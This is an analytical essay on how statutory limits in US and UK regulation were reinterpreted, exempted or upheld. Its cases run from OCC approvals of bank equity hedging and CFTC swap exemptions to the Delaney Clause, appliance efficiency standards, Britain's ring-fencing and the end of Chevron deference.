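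A footnote required the Comptroller to stay "within reasonable bounds" and gave a general travel agency as an example of a business that might fall outside them. The Comptroller's office, the OCC, developed a more detailed test. It asks whether a new activity is equivalent to a recognized banking activity or a logical outgrowth of one, whether it benefits the bank or its customers, and whether its risks resemble those that banks already take. Once the OCC approves an activity, it counts as recognized, which makes the test easier for the next applicant to meet.

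### From annuities to corporate stock

The test suited derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share, a barrel of oil or an interest rate. *The Quiet Metamorphosis*, by the legal scholar Saule Omarova, traces how the OCC let banks into this business. Its abstract, reprinted in Legal History Blog's *Omarova on How Derivatives Changed the 'Business of Banking'* (2009), points to a large body of OCC letters to individual banks.

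The letters came with conditions. In one, the OCC allowed options and forwards on shares if the bank settled them in cash, served customers and did not speculate for itself. A 1995 letter concerned a bank that wanted to hedge commodity contracts by taking delivery of the goods. According to the OCC (2015), the bank had said that physical delivery would make up no more than 5% of its hedges.

In December 1999 several banks asked to own shares, which the 1933 restriction seemed to rule out. Suppose a bank sells a customer an option on 1,000 shares. If the option's value rises by 40 cents per share for every dollar the share price rises, the bank can cover itself by holding 400 shares, because a one-dollar rise then costs it about $400 on the option and earns it $400 on the shares. As the share price moves, that ratio changes and the bank has to buy or sell shares. Before this request, banks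 had kept such shares in a separate company under the same parent. That company had to borrow at higher rates than the bank and sometimes needed its own staff.

GAO's *Equity Hedging* (2001), a report by Congress's investigative office, describes what the OCC did next. The OCC's lawyers set out their reasoning in an internal memorandum on July 13, 2000. A week later, officials began telling the banks orally that they could go ahead if their examiners approved their risk controls. Examiners could discuss the decision with other banks but could not give them the memorandum. The OCC published its interpretation only in September, after Representative James Leach, a sponsor of the 1999 repeal of Glass-Steagall, questioned it.

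The securities industry could challenge the Federal Reserve Board's 1987 approvals because the Board had published them, but the OCC did not publish its July 2000 decision, so nobody outside the banks knew about it or could challenge it. The OCC's chief counsel told GAO that the decision affected only a handful of banks and that publishing it might have tempted others into a business they should avoid.

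GAO criticized the secrecy but found the OCC's legal interpretation reasonable. It accepted that buying shares to hedge a permitted contract was incidental to banking and that the 1933 limits did not forbid it. Hedging its contracts also makes a bank safer. GAO's agreement matters because the best-known account of these decisions is by a critic, Omarova. Gibson Dunn (2021), a law firm, describes her work as distrustful of activities outside traditional commercial banking from her earliest writings, a reputation GAO did not have.

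The business grew quickly. GAO reports that the worldwide notional amount of equity derivatives tripled between 1995 and 2000, from $630 billion to almost $1.9 trillion. The notional amount is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and it is far larger than what they stand to lose. Omarova's *From Gramm-Leach-Bliley to Dodd-Frank* (2011) puts the notional amount of all derivatives at US commercial banks at $91.1 trillion in early 2005 and $144.8 trillion two years later. At the end of 2005, five banks held 96% of the total. These figures don't show how much smaller the business would have been if affiliates had gone on holding the shares.

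In 2020 the OCC proposed to put its derivatives letters into a regulation. Cleary Gottlieb (2020), a law firm, said the proposal condensed decades of interpretations and warned that it might omit some of what the letters allowed. Banks kept sending requests, and OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1185* (2025) answers some that wanted to use their hedging shares as collateral for short-term borrowing. A later letter, described in Mondaq's *Gas Included*, allows national banks to hold cryptocurrency to pay blockchain network fees, again as an activity incidental to the business of banking.

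Menand and Ricks, in *Federal Corporate Law and the Business of Banking*, think that the Supreme Court and the OCC misread the 1863 provision from the start. They read it as corporation law, which sets out what a chartered body may do, rather than as a regulatory statute. In their view, national banks were meant to expand the money supply, and Congress did not intend to let them enter any business an official found similar to banking. If they are right, the OCC's main error was to ask how closely a new activity resembled the last one it had approved.

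### An exemption for swaps

A futures contract is a standardized agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 required traders to use an approved exchange for futures in farm products, and in 1974 Congress extended the requirement to almost everything else. It also created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to enforce the act.

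In the 1980s, banks began to sell swaps, in which two parties exchange payments. For example, a company might pay 5% a year on $100 million and receive whatever the market interest rate turned out to be. Because banks arranged these contracts privately rather than on an exchange, a swap that counted as a futures contract was illegal, and the party that lost money could ask a court to cancel it.

The CFTC said in a 1989 policy statement that it would not treat most swaps as futures if the parties tailored the terms to their needs, relied on each other's credit and did not market the contracts to the public. The statement reduced the risk of enforcement but did not bind judges. In 1990 a federal court in New York held that certain contracts for North Sea oil, which traders had considered legally safe, were futures. The CFTC then issued an interpretation treating the contracts as ordinary forward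 sales, which the Commodity Exchange Act did not cover.

Traders wanted more certainty than an agency's opinion could give them, and Congress provided it in 1992 by letting the CFTC exempt contracts from the requirement to trade on an exchange. The exemption had to be in the public interest, and the parties had to be suitable, such as banks and large companies. House and Senate negotiators added that the CFTC did not first have to decide whether the contracts were futures, and so whether the law applied to them.

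The CFTC exempted most swaps in January 1993 and many energy contracts that April. Anyone who later challenged the exemptions in court would have had to show that the agency had misused an express power, which is much harder than showing that it had misread a word in the law.

In 1998 the CFTC's new chair, Brooksley Born, asked for public comment on whether swaps needed more regulation. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected that merely asking the question could cast doubt on existing contracts. Congress then barred the CFTC for several months from issuing new swap rules. Exemptions can become hard to withdraw once firms rely on them. By 1998 firms had built a very large market on the 1993 exemption, so even discussing its withdrawal looked dangerous.

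According to Mondaq's *Energy Commodities*, lawyers still worried in 1999 that complicated forward contracts for gas and electricity might be illegal futures. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 removed most of that doubt by excluding swaps between large parties from the exchange requirement. By then, the notional amount of all privately traded derivatives had grown to over $95 trillion, from $41 trillion in 1995, according to GAO. The Congressional Research Service (2003) contrasted the CFTC's oversight of exchange-traded derivatives with the position of those traded privately.

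Swaps contributed to the near-failure of the insurer AIG in 2008, and two years later Congress reversed most of the exclusion. The Dodd-Frank Act required traders to put standardized swaps through clearinghouses, which guarantee payment, and to trade many of them on regulated platforms. Banks soon found a gap in the CFTC's guidance on foreign trades. Greenberger (2019), a law professor and former CFTC official, argues that the guidance covered foreign subsidiaries whose American parents guaranteed their swaps, so the banks removed the guarantees and booked the swaps abroad.

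### Loans to a bank's relatives

Since 1933, Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act has limited what a bank may do for its affiliates. Under the limits Omarova describes, a bank may commit no more than 10% of its capital to transactions with one affiliate and no more than 20% to transactions with all of them. It must take collateral for its loans to affiliates, worth at least 130% of the loan if the collateral is corporate stock, and it may not buy their bad assets. These limits protect the bank and stop affiliates from using its federal deposit insurance.

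The Federal Reserve Board could exempt transactions from section 23A if it found an exemption to be "in the public interest" and consistent with the section's purposes. Few people paid attention to this power until 1999, because Glass-Steagall kept the riskiest businesses out of banking groups. Supporters of the 1999 repeal then pointed to section 23A as proof that banks would stay safe without that separation. Congress had written section 23A to support the separation, which was a stronger rule. After the repeal, section 23A had to replace that rule, and the Board could still grant exemptions.

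Requests for exemptions increased. In letters of 2005 and 2007, the Board let Bank of America's and Wachovia's banks borrow shares from their own securities firms, partly to hedge the equity derivatives that the OCC had approved. The banks had to revalue the loans daily and borrow only shares with a ready market. The Board counted as a public benefit the cheaper borrowing, which would make the banks more competitive in derivatives. Omarova accepts that the Board carefully assessed the risk to each bank, but objects that it never considered how the deals together might affect the financial system. She also points out that section 23A itself deals with the safety of individual banks.

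On August 20, 2007, after the market for risky mortgages had collapsed, the Board issued three nearly identical letters to Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. The letters let their banks finance mortgage-backed and similar securities through affiliated securities firms, which passed the money on to outside investors. Over the next three years, further exemptions let banks finance affiliated derivatives dealers, money market funds and even automotive companies. Omarova concludes that the Board had made section 23A irrelevant during the crisis. She doesn't claim that the earlier exemptions caused the crisis, which she admits would be very hard to prove.

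Her record also underrepresents refusals, because banks tend to drop a request when officials signal informally that they will refuse it, and regulators rarely publish refusals. The published letters therefore make the Board look more permissive than it was. But they are strong evidence about 2007 to 2010, when the Board openly used the exemptions to keep credit flowing.

Many people would defend that choice, since keeping the limit on loans and letting securities firms fail might have hurt the banks more. Omarova sees a problem with any rule that officials will predictably lift in an emergency, because financial groups can take risks expecting that their banks will be able to rescue them. *Who's Looking Out for the Banks*, a law review article, goes further, arguing that regulators routinely waive or dilute these limits, especially in crises.

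The Dodd-Frank Act kept the exemption power but ended the Board's exclusive control of it. For a national bank, the OCC must now agree to an exemption, and the federal deposit insurer can object. Exemptions are still possible. FindKnowDo's *Fed Approves a Foreign Affiliate Transaction Exemption* describes one for a bank that wanted to reorganize a foreign securities affiliate.

### Banks that were not banks

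The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 keeps most commercial companies, such as retailers and manufacturers, from owning banks. From 1970 it defined a bank as an institution that both made commercial loans and accepted deposits that customers had "a legal right to withdraw on demand." An institution that did only one of these was not a bank under the act, even if it had a bank charter and federal deposit insurance.

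In 1980 the conglomerate Gulf & Western bought a small California bank and got rid of its commercial loans. Other companies copied the idea, and within a few years the Comptroller had hundreds of applications for "nonbank banks". Some came from banking groups that wanted branches in states where the law kept them out.

The Federal Reserve Board tried to close the gap in 1984 by widening both halves of the definition. It counted deposits payable on demand "as a matter of practice", which covered some interest-paying checking accounts where the institution could require notice before a withdrawal but almost never did. It also counted buying commercial paper or another bank's certificates of deposit as making commercial loans.

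Dimension Financial, a company that planned a chain of nonbank banks, challenged the rule. The Supreme Court struck it down without dissent in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986). The Court reasoned that a customer whose bank could demand notice had no legal right to immediate payment, even if the bank usually paid on request, and that nobody in the industry called a certificate of deposit a commercial loan. The Board argued that its rule served the act's purpose, but the Court replied that the act was a compromise and that Congress, not the Board, had to fix any weakness in it.

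The Board lost both the 1984 commercial paper case, where it had permitted too much, and *Dimension*, where it had restricted too much, because the statutory wording was clear. A precise definition therefore protects a restriction from an agency that would like to loosen it, but it also protects firms that have built a business just outside the definition.

In 1987 Congress expanded the definition to cover almost every bank with federal deposit insurance. It let the existing nonbank banks continue but limited most of them to 7% growth a year. It also made an exception for industrial loan companies, a type of lender that a few states, notably Utah, had chartered since the early 20th century to make small loans to workers. These companies' assets grew from $3.8 billion in 1987 to more than $140 billion by 2004, much of it in companies owned by large financial firms.

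Walmart applied to open an industrial bank in 2005. Community banks, unions and members of Congress objected, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) suspended decisions on such applications, and Walmart withdrew in 2007. But the exception survived. BMW owns an industrial bank in Utah, and in 2020 the FDIC approved new ones for the payments company Square and the student-loan servicer Nelnet.

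### The Volcker Rule

*Volcker Rule* (Whitehead 2011) examined Section 619 of the Dodd-Frank Act soon after it passed. The section prohibits banking groups from "proprietary trading", or trading with their own money for short-term profit, and restricts their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. It also limits dealings between a bank and the funds it runs, which is why, Omarova notes, Wall Street lawyers nicknamed part of it "Super 23A".

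The ban has large exceptions. A bank may hold securities to make a market for customers, as long as its holdings do not exceed the customers' "reasonably expected near term demands", and it may trade to hedge its own risks. But a bank that buys $50 million of bonds may be stocking up for customers, offsetting another position or betting that prices will rise, and the trade looks the same in each case. Congress left five agencies to write rules for telling these purposes apart.

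Regulators took more than three years to issue the final rule, in December 2013. In the meantime, JPMorgan Chase lost over $6 billion on credit derivatives that it had described as a hedge, which strengthened the argument for strict rules. Under the final rule, regulators presumed that a position held for less than 60 days was a trading position unless the bank proved otherwise. Each market-making desk had to show by analysis how much its customers were likely to want.

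Within weeks the American Bankers Association sued over a type of investment that many small banks owned and would have had to sell. The agencies issued an exemption in January 2014, and the association dropped its case before any court ruled. When the agencies later loosened the rule, it was hard to think of anyone with standing to sue.

Congress made the first large change in 2018, when it exempted most banks with up to $10 billion in assets, few of which did much trading. The agencies went further in 2019. They dropped the 60-day presumption and, for banks without large trading operations, replaced it with a presumption that positions held for 60 days or longer were not trading positions. The largest banks no longer had to apply the test of short-term intent and instead used a definition from the rules on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators would also presume that a market-making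 desk complied if it stayed within risk limits that the bank itself had set to match customer demand.

In 2020 the agencies loosened the fund restrictions to let banks invest in several more kinds of fund, including qualifying venture capital funds. In 2013 they had refused to exclude venture capital funds from the restrictions, partly because they doubted that the statute allowed it.

The agencies argued that the original rule was so complicated that banks avoided useful trades for fear of breaking it. The argument had some merit, since even supporters of the ban had complained about the rule's length. Martin Gruenberg, who voted against the 2019 changes on the FDIC's board, thought the changes left so many financial instruments outside the rule that they effectively undid the ban on proprietary trading. Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right, because the banks' trading records are not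 public. The large banks had closed their openly labeled proprietary desks soon after 2010, and they did not reopen them after the revisions.

Section 619 still bans proprietary trading, and the agencies have made no changes as large as those of 2019 and 2020 since then. They could tighten the rule again without a new statute, but the banks could challenge that in court.

### How long the limits lasted

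The periods in the table run from the date of the relevant statutory wording to the first decision that allowed substantial business. They are rough and depend on the starting point chosen. Section 23A lasted 74 years by this measure, but for 66 of them Glass-Steagall was the main restraint. The ban on buying stock mattered less before banks sold derivatives on shares. Section 20 held for 54 years before the Board's first approvals in 1987. The limits gave way when firms could profit from testing them, which happened early for nonbank banks and late for section 20.

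| Limit | Route | Time from enactment to substantial loosening | Later action by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| National banks may not buy stock for themselves | Reinterpretation of "the business of banking" | 67 years (1933–2000) | Moved some derivatives out of banks in 2010, then let most of them back in 2014 |
| Futures must trade on an exchange | Exemption authority, after an informal policy for swaps | 15 years to the policy (1974–1989), 19 to the exemption | Ratified in 2000, largely reversed in 2010 |
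| Section 23A limits on dealings with affiliates | Exemption authority | 74 years (1933–2007), or 8 from the repeal of Glass-Steagall | Partly reversed in 2010, when the Board lost sole control of exemptions |
| Commercial companies may not own banks | Restructuring to miss a definition | 10 years (1970–1980) | Reversed in 1987, with an exception for industrial loan companies |
| Volcker Rule | Revision of the implementing rule | 9 years (2010–2019) | Exempted most small banks in 2018, but neither ratified nor reversed the agencies' changes |

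## Which statutory limits held, and at what cost?

The best-known limits in American finance are the ones that failed, so they can't show how often limits fail or what makes one last. Courts did stop some regulators early. In *Camp* (1971), for example, the Supreme Court stopped the Comptroller. Outside American finance, three limits have kept much of their force: a ban on food additives that cause cancer, a rule against weakening federal efficiency standards for appliances, and Britain's separation of retail from investment banking. All three had drawbacks, and officials found ways around parts of them.

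### A ban with no exception for small risks

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that a new food additive was safe before using it. Representative James Delaney got Congress to add a sentence, now called the Delaney Clause, which says that no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer" in people or animals. He was reacting to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had allowed small amounts of a cancer-causing pesticide in food. Congress put nearly the same words into a 1960 law on color additives.

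Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, explains that the FDA's scientists decide whether a test was appropriate and whether the additive caused the animals' tumors. Once they decide that the additive causes cancer, the clause does not let the FDA consider anything else. Merrill, a law professor, had been the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s.

In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA relied on an old legal principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles, and claimed "inherent authority" to ignore risks below one in a million.

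Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". For comparison, the judges cited an estimate that eating one peanut with the permitted level of mold toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. The same law required the FDA to consider several factors, such as likely exposure, for every other hazard, but required a ban whenever a substance was found to cause cancer. Scientists had also asked Congress in 1960 to let officials permit tiny amounts, and a House committee had refused because this would weaken the clause.

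During the lawsuit the FDA tried a second argument, similar to the Federal Reserve's treatment of "engaged principally". It said a substance with a trivial risk did not "induce cancer" in the sense Congress meant. The judges saw this as the same claim in a new form and gave it no deference because they thought Congress's intent was clear. The FDA had also written earlier that both dyes caused cancer in animals. According to congressional reports that Merrill cites, FDA staff and the commissioner were at first unwilling to use the exception for trivial risks, and the Justice Department reportedly pressed the commissioner to withdraw his cancer finding. The Justice Department defended the narrower meaning of "induce cancer" before the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case.

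The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost a similar case over pesticides. The clause did not cover residues on raw crops, or residues in processed food that stayed within the limit for the raw crop. For example, if the limit for raw tomatoes was 2 parts per million, tomato paste with 2 parts per million was legal. But if processing concentrated the residue to 6 parts per million, the pesticide became a food additive and the clause applied. In 1988 the EPA decided to keep permitting several cancer-causing pesticides that concentrated in this way, because it considered the risk negligible.

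The Ninth Circuit set that decision aside for four pesticides in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The EPA admitted that its interpretation was new and that officials had applied the clause literally for 30 years. The judges acknowledged that many experts thought the clause unwise, but said any change was "for Congress to direct".

### How better tests widened the ban

A fixed rule often loses its effect as technology changes, but the Delaney Clause became stricter. It set the permitted amount at zero, so every improvement in measurement could bring more substances under it.

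In 1957 W. C. Hueper, a government cancer scientist who supported a ban, could name only four direct food additives, eight food colors and three classes of contaminants as likely targets. Chemists at the time usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. By the early 1980s they could measure far smaller amounts. Merrill describes a survey from those years that found 60 chemicals in 120 foods, and he calculates that 39 of the chemicals would probably have escaped detection in 1955.

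Scientists were also testing more chemicals. According to figures the cosmetics industry gave the D.C. Circuit, the number of known human carcinogens rose from four in 1958 to 37 in 1978, when more than 500 substances were known to cause cancer in animals. Researchers later found natural carcinogens in ordinary foods. Congress had expected to ban a few dangerous and unnecessary chemicals, but the same wording now threatened products that people had used for decades.

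The FDA responded by applying the clause to fewer substances. It decided that industrial pollutants in fish were not "food additives" because they served no purpose in food. It treated peanut butter made from moldy peanuts as outside the clause, but never explained why. It also approved a dye that contained a cancer-causing impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. Another appeals court upheld that decision in 1984. By 1988 the FDA had used the clause to keep a substance out of food only four times.

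The clause also offered little protection when the FDA left an old approval in place. In 1990 the FDA ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics because the dye caused thyroid tumors in rats, but manufacturers could keep putting it in food. The FDA did not revoke the food approval until January 2025, 35 years later, after consumer groups had petitioned it to apply the clause.

### The price of a zero limit

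A zero limit for one hazard can push firms toward another, a problem nobody seems to have raised with Congress in 1960. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer. The manufacturer might switch to a dye that doesn't cause cancer but has a one-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect.

The pesticide rules had a similar flaw. The National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* examined how the clause affected cancer risk and new farm chemicals. As the Ninth Circuit summarized the study, whether a residue concentrates in processing may have little to do with how dangerous it is, so the clause could remove one pesticide and leave a riskier one in use. After the Supreme Court refused to review *Les v. Reilly*, the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that at least 32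 pesticides might be banned. Both courts discussed these harms as possibilities, and neither had figures on how often firms had switched to a riskier substance.

The EPA was slow to carry out the ruling. GAO found in 1994 that the agency had proposed to revoke the processed-food limits at issue in the case but had not yet revoked the matching limits for raw food, even though its own policy required it to.

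In 1977, the FDA proposed to ban the popular sweetener saccharin under the clause, after studies found tumors in rats. Many diabetics depended on saccharin, and Congress blocked the ban within months, then kept renewing the block. Scientists later concluded that the tumors resulted from a process in rats that does not occur in people.

In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer covered them. Residues in both raw and processed food now had to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and the EPA had to take particular account of children. The clause still applies to dyes, animal drugs and other additives, although several newspapers reported that Congress had repealed it.

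This loosened the rules for some pesticides and tightened them for others. Because the courts had refused to let the EPA create an exception, manufacturers had to bargain for one in Congress, where consumer and environmental groups could ask for something in return. By contrast, opponents of the Federal Reserve's 25% limit could only send in comments.

### Standards that may only rise

Congress can also let an agency change a standard in only one direction. In 1978 it ordered the Department of Energy to set mandatory efficiency standards for home appliances. The department missed several deadlines and then decided that none of the nine priority products needed a standard. A federal court rejected that decision in 1985. Manufacturers and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then negotiated a bill that Congress passed in 1987. The act protected manufacturers from differing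 state standards and itself set the first federal standards.

The 1987 act required the department to review the standards on a schedule. Under the act, the secretary of energy "may not prescribe any amended standard" that lets a product use more energy or lowers its required efficiency. Lawyers call this an anti-backsliding clause.

The main test concerned central air conditioners. Their SEER rating measures the cooling they provide per unit of electricity over a season. Congress had set the minimum for most models at 10. On January 22, 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president, the government's official journal published a rule from the previous administration that raised the minimum to 13, starting in 2006.

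The new officials postponed the rule's effective date twice without asking for public comment, the second time indefinitely. In 2002 they withdrew the rule and set the minimum at 12. They argued that the anti-backsliding clause protected a standard only after its effective date, which they had postponed.

NRDC, consumer groups and ten states challenged this. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit held that the clause protects a standard from the day the department publishes it. The act measures the department's deadlines by publication and never mentions the kind of effective date the department relied on. If the department had won, officials could have suspended any new standard and then weakened it. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NRDC v. Abraham* notes that the court also found the change unlawful under the general law on agency procedure.

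The ruling restored the minimum rating of 13. For the same cooling, a unit rated 13 uses about 23% less electricity than one rated 10 (1 − 10/13), and a unit rated 12 uses about 17% less. BuildingGreen's *Court Rules for Air Conditioner Efficiency* gives the electricity savings as 30% and 20%, but those are the increases in the rating.

The clause does not require officials to tighten standards, and the 2001 air conditioner rule came seven years late. Officials can also exempt a product from its standard by putting it in a new class. In 2020 the department created a class, with no standard, for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle in under an hour. The next administration abolished the class.

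### Appliance standards in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Department of Energy proposed to withdraw or loosen standards for more than a dozen products. Any final rule that does this can be challenged under *Abraham*, where the department had also described its action partly as a withdrawal.

Congress had an easier method under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both chambers cancel a recent rule and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one without a new law. That same month the president signed resolutions canceling several Department of Energy rules, including a standard for tankless gas water heaters. Another covered how manufacturers certify and label their products, and the department's *Energy Conservation Program for Appliance Standards* (2025) carried out that cancellation in September. The anti-backsliding clause binds the secretary, not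 Congress, so it did not prevent the cancellations.

A court can also remove a standard. The Fifth Circuit ruled for states that challenged the department's 2024 standard for stoves and cooktops.

The department has also tried to make new standards harder to issue. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced in July a proposal to change the Process Rule, the department's procedure for setting standards. Despite the announcement's title, standards already in force would remain. In the DOE Alumni Network's *DOE's Proposed Process Rule Revisions* (2026), former officials object that the act requires the department to judge each product on its merits, and that extra hurdles could strand money manufacturers have already invested.

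A one-way rule prevents officials from correcting a standard that turns out to be too strict. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) reports that people still disagree, in rulemakings, lawsuits and Congress, about whether the program has the right balance of costs and benefits. A careful official who knows that a standard can never be lowered might also set it lower in the first place.

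### Britain's ring-fence

After the 2008 financial crisis, the UK Parliament passed the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which made large banks put ordinary customers' deposits into a legally separate, "ring-fenced" bank. The group that owns the ring-fenced bank may still own an investment bank, which Glass-Steagall did not allow. The separation took effect in 2019.

Parliament fixed the main elements in the act. Taking deposits is a "core" activity that belongs inside the ring-fence, and dealing in investments for the bank's own account is an "excluded" activity that belongs outside. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, must keep the ring-fenced bank independent of the rest of its group. With the Treasury's consent, the PRA can break up a group that undermines the separation.

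The Treasury decides much of the rest by order. It can set the size at which the rules begin to apply, create exceptions to the ban on dealing, and add new prohibitions. These orders are secondary legislation. Ministers draft them, and Parliament can reject them but normally cannot amend them.

The Treasury has used these powers to loosen the regime. In 2025 it raised the core deposit threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion. The same package, outlined in A&O Shearman's *HM Treasury Statement on Reforms to Bank Ring-Fencing*, exempted retail-focused groups whose investment banking amounts to less than 10% of their Tier 1 capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first). According to MPA's *UK banks gain more lending flexibility under revised ring-fencing regime*, the rules now cover five institutions: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK.

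In May 2026 the Treasury proposed larger changes. Its *Safeguarding Stability Enabling Growth* promises a bill to amend the 2013 framework but says ring-fencing will still protect depositors and small businesses. A&O Shearman's *UK HMT report on ring-fencing review* (2026) says the bill would remove some detailed requirements from primary legislation and let the PRA drop rules that other requirements make redundant. The regime would then rest mainly on secondary legislation and PRA rules, according to Financial Institutions News' *Update on plans for ring-fencing reform* (2026).

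The Treasury also plans a "New Growth Allowance", which would let ring-fenced banks do business that the regime otherwise prohibits, according to Linklaters' *HM Treasury set out plans to ease ring fencing rules for banks*. MPA puts the upper limit at 10%. HM Treasury's *Ring Fencing Consultation* (2026) invited comments until September 8 on changes to secondary legislation. Ministers are expected to make those changes once Parliament has passed the bill, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT policy paper safeguarding stability enabling growth* (2026). PwC's *HMT and PRA consult on ring-fencing reforms* (2026) reports that the PRA has proposed removing its rules on services that a ring-fenced bank shares with the rest of its group.

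Some of these changes may be sensible, since Britain now has better procedures for handling a failing bank than it had in 2013. Even so, the ring-fence is the weakest of the three examples of a limit that held. Ministers could raise a percentage that they set by order without another act, as the Federal Reserve did with its revenue limit. The ring-fence has also been in force for only seven years, and section 20 of Glass-Steagall lasted far longer than that before it was first weakened.

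### How long do laws survive?

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies that US voters decided in close referendums since 1900. He used a regression discontinuity design, comparing policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed. Chance largely decides a vote of 50.5% to 49.5%, so the two groups should be alike in most other ways.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in effect 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. If, hypothetically, 20% of narrowly defeated policies were eventually in force, more than 60% of narrowly passed ones would be. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns in Congress and in other countries' referendums. For policies with more than 55% support, he estimates that the effect after 100 years is about a quarter smaller, because many of them would have passed later anyway.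 He also found signs that policies are less durable when politicians can bargain over their details.

Local votes on land conservation are less persistent. Towns that narrowly reject a proposal later hold about 0.5 more such referendums than towns that narrowly approve one, and pass about 0.28 more, so they often reverse the first defeat.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), the political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan estimated what affects the time until Congress amends a major federal act. They found that acts passed under divided government, when no single party controls both Congress and the presidency, were more likely to be amended. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it.

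*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, examines federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. It finds that Congress regularly ends such programs, contrary to the common belief that they never die. Programs were more likely to end when the partisan makeup of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them, which fits the idea of coalitional drift.

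This research records whether a policy is in force, whether Congress has amended or ended it, or whether voters have taken up the question again. None of it measures whether a law still restricts anyone. Section 20, for example, would count as in force until 1999, although the Federal Reserve had been loosening it for 12 years. A program can likewise keep its name and budget while its officials approve every request. Hacker's argument implies that erosion will be more common where repeal is difficult, but these data cannot test that.

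### Why these limits may have held

These three cases can only suggest hypotheses, because they were chosen for having limits that lasted. One hypothesis is that a restriction best resists reinterpretation when it attaches a fixed consequence to a plain fact. Judges could see that the FDA had found cancer in animals, or that 12 is less than 13, but they had no similar way to check whether a firm was "engaged principally" in underwriting.

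For a limit to hold, someone outside the industry must also be able to sue. Consumer groups brought the Delaney cases, and states joined NRDC against the Department of Energy. The energy act helped by giving anyone "adversely affected" by a standard 60 days to challenge it in an appeals court. But a willing plaintiff is not enough, since the securities industry sued over section 20 and lost on the main point.

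Publicity probably matters as well. The FDA and the Department of Energy had to publish their decisions, so opponents could challenge them. Opponents had no such chance when the Comptroller's office privately let banks buy shares in 2000.

A rigid limit may also last longer if the legislature is willing to repair it. In 1996, Congress changed the pesticide rules, which removed the strongest complaint against the Delaney Clause and left the rest of the clause in place. But a legislature can use the same power to remove protections, as Congress did with several appliance rules in 2025.

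The ring-fence does not fit these hypotheses well. It has survived so far without private lawsuits, and ministers have wide power to change its details. That power may have made reinterpretation unnecessary, because a government could loosen the rule by order.

The limits may also have held because less money was at stake. Two dyes for lipstick and face powder were worth far less to their makers than corporate underwriting was to the largest American banks. If the cosmetics industry had stood to gain as much, it might have kept returning to the FDA with new arguments, as Bankers Trust did with the Federal Reserve after losing in 1984.

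## How far can US agencies reinterpret a statute since courts stopped deferring to them?

The Second Circuit upheld the Federal Reserve Board's 5% revenue limit in 1988 because the judges found the Board's reading of "engaged principally" reasonable. Since June 2024, that has not been enough, because federal judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency that wants to loosen or tighten a restriction by redefining a term now has to persuade them that its reading is the best one. But this test only matters if someone with standing sues, and it does little to constrain officials who leave a law unenforced.

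### The end of Chevron deference

Deference took its modern form in a case about a loosened restriction, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required companies to get a permit before building a new "stationary source" of pollution in areas with dirty air. The EPA let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could add a boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's rule.

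Under *Chevron*, judges first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, they applied its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to defer to any permissible reading by the agency. In *Chevron* itself, the Court deferred to the EPA even though the agency had changed its reading. From 2005, an agency could also override a court's earlier reading of an ambiguous statute.

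*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), by law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, measured how agencies fared under this system, using 1,558 agency interpretations in federal appeals decisions from 2003 to 2013.

| How the judges reviewed the agency's reading | Share of cases the agency won |
|---|---|
| *Chevron* deference | 77.4% |
| Respect for a persuasive reading, without deference | 56.0% |
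| No special weight | 38.5% |

When judges reached the second step of *Chevron*, agencies won about 94% of the time. The gaps in the table probably exaggerate the effect of deference, because judges who already agreed with an agency could choose the more deferential standard.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron*, which federal courts had cited in more than 18,000 opinions, according to the Cato Institute. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Courts had come to justify *Chevron* by presuming that Congress wants the agency to settle any ambiguity in a statute it administers. The majority called this presumption a fiction, reasoning that many ambiguities are accidental and that judges resolve ambiguities in every other kind of case.

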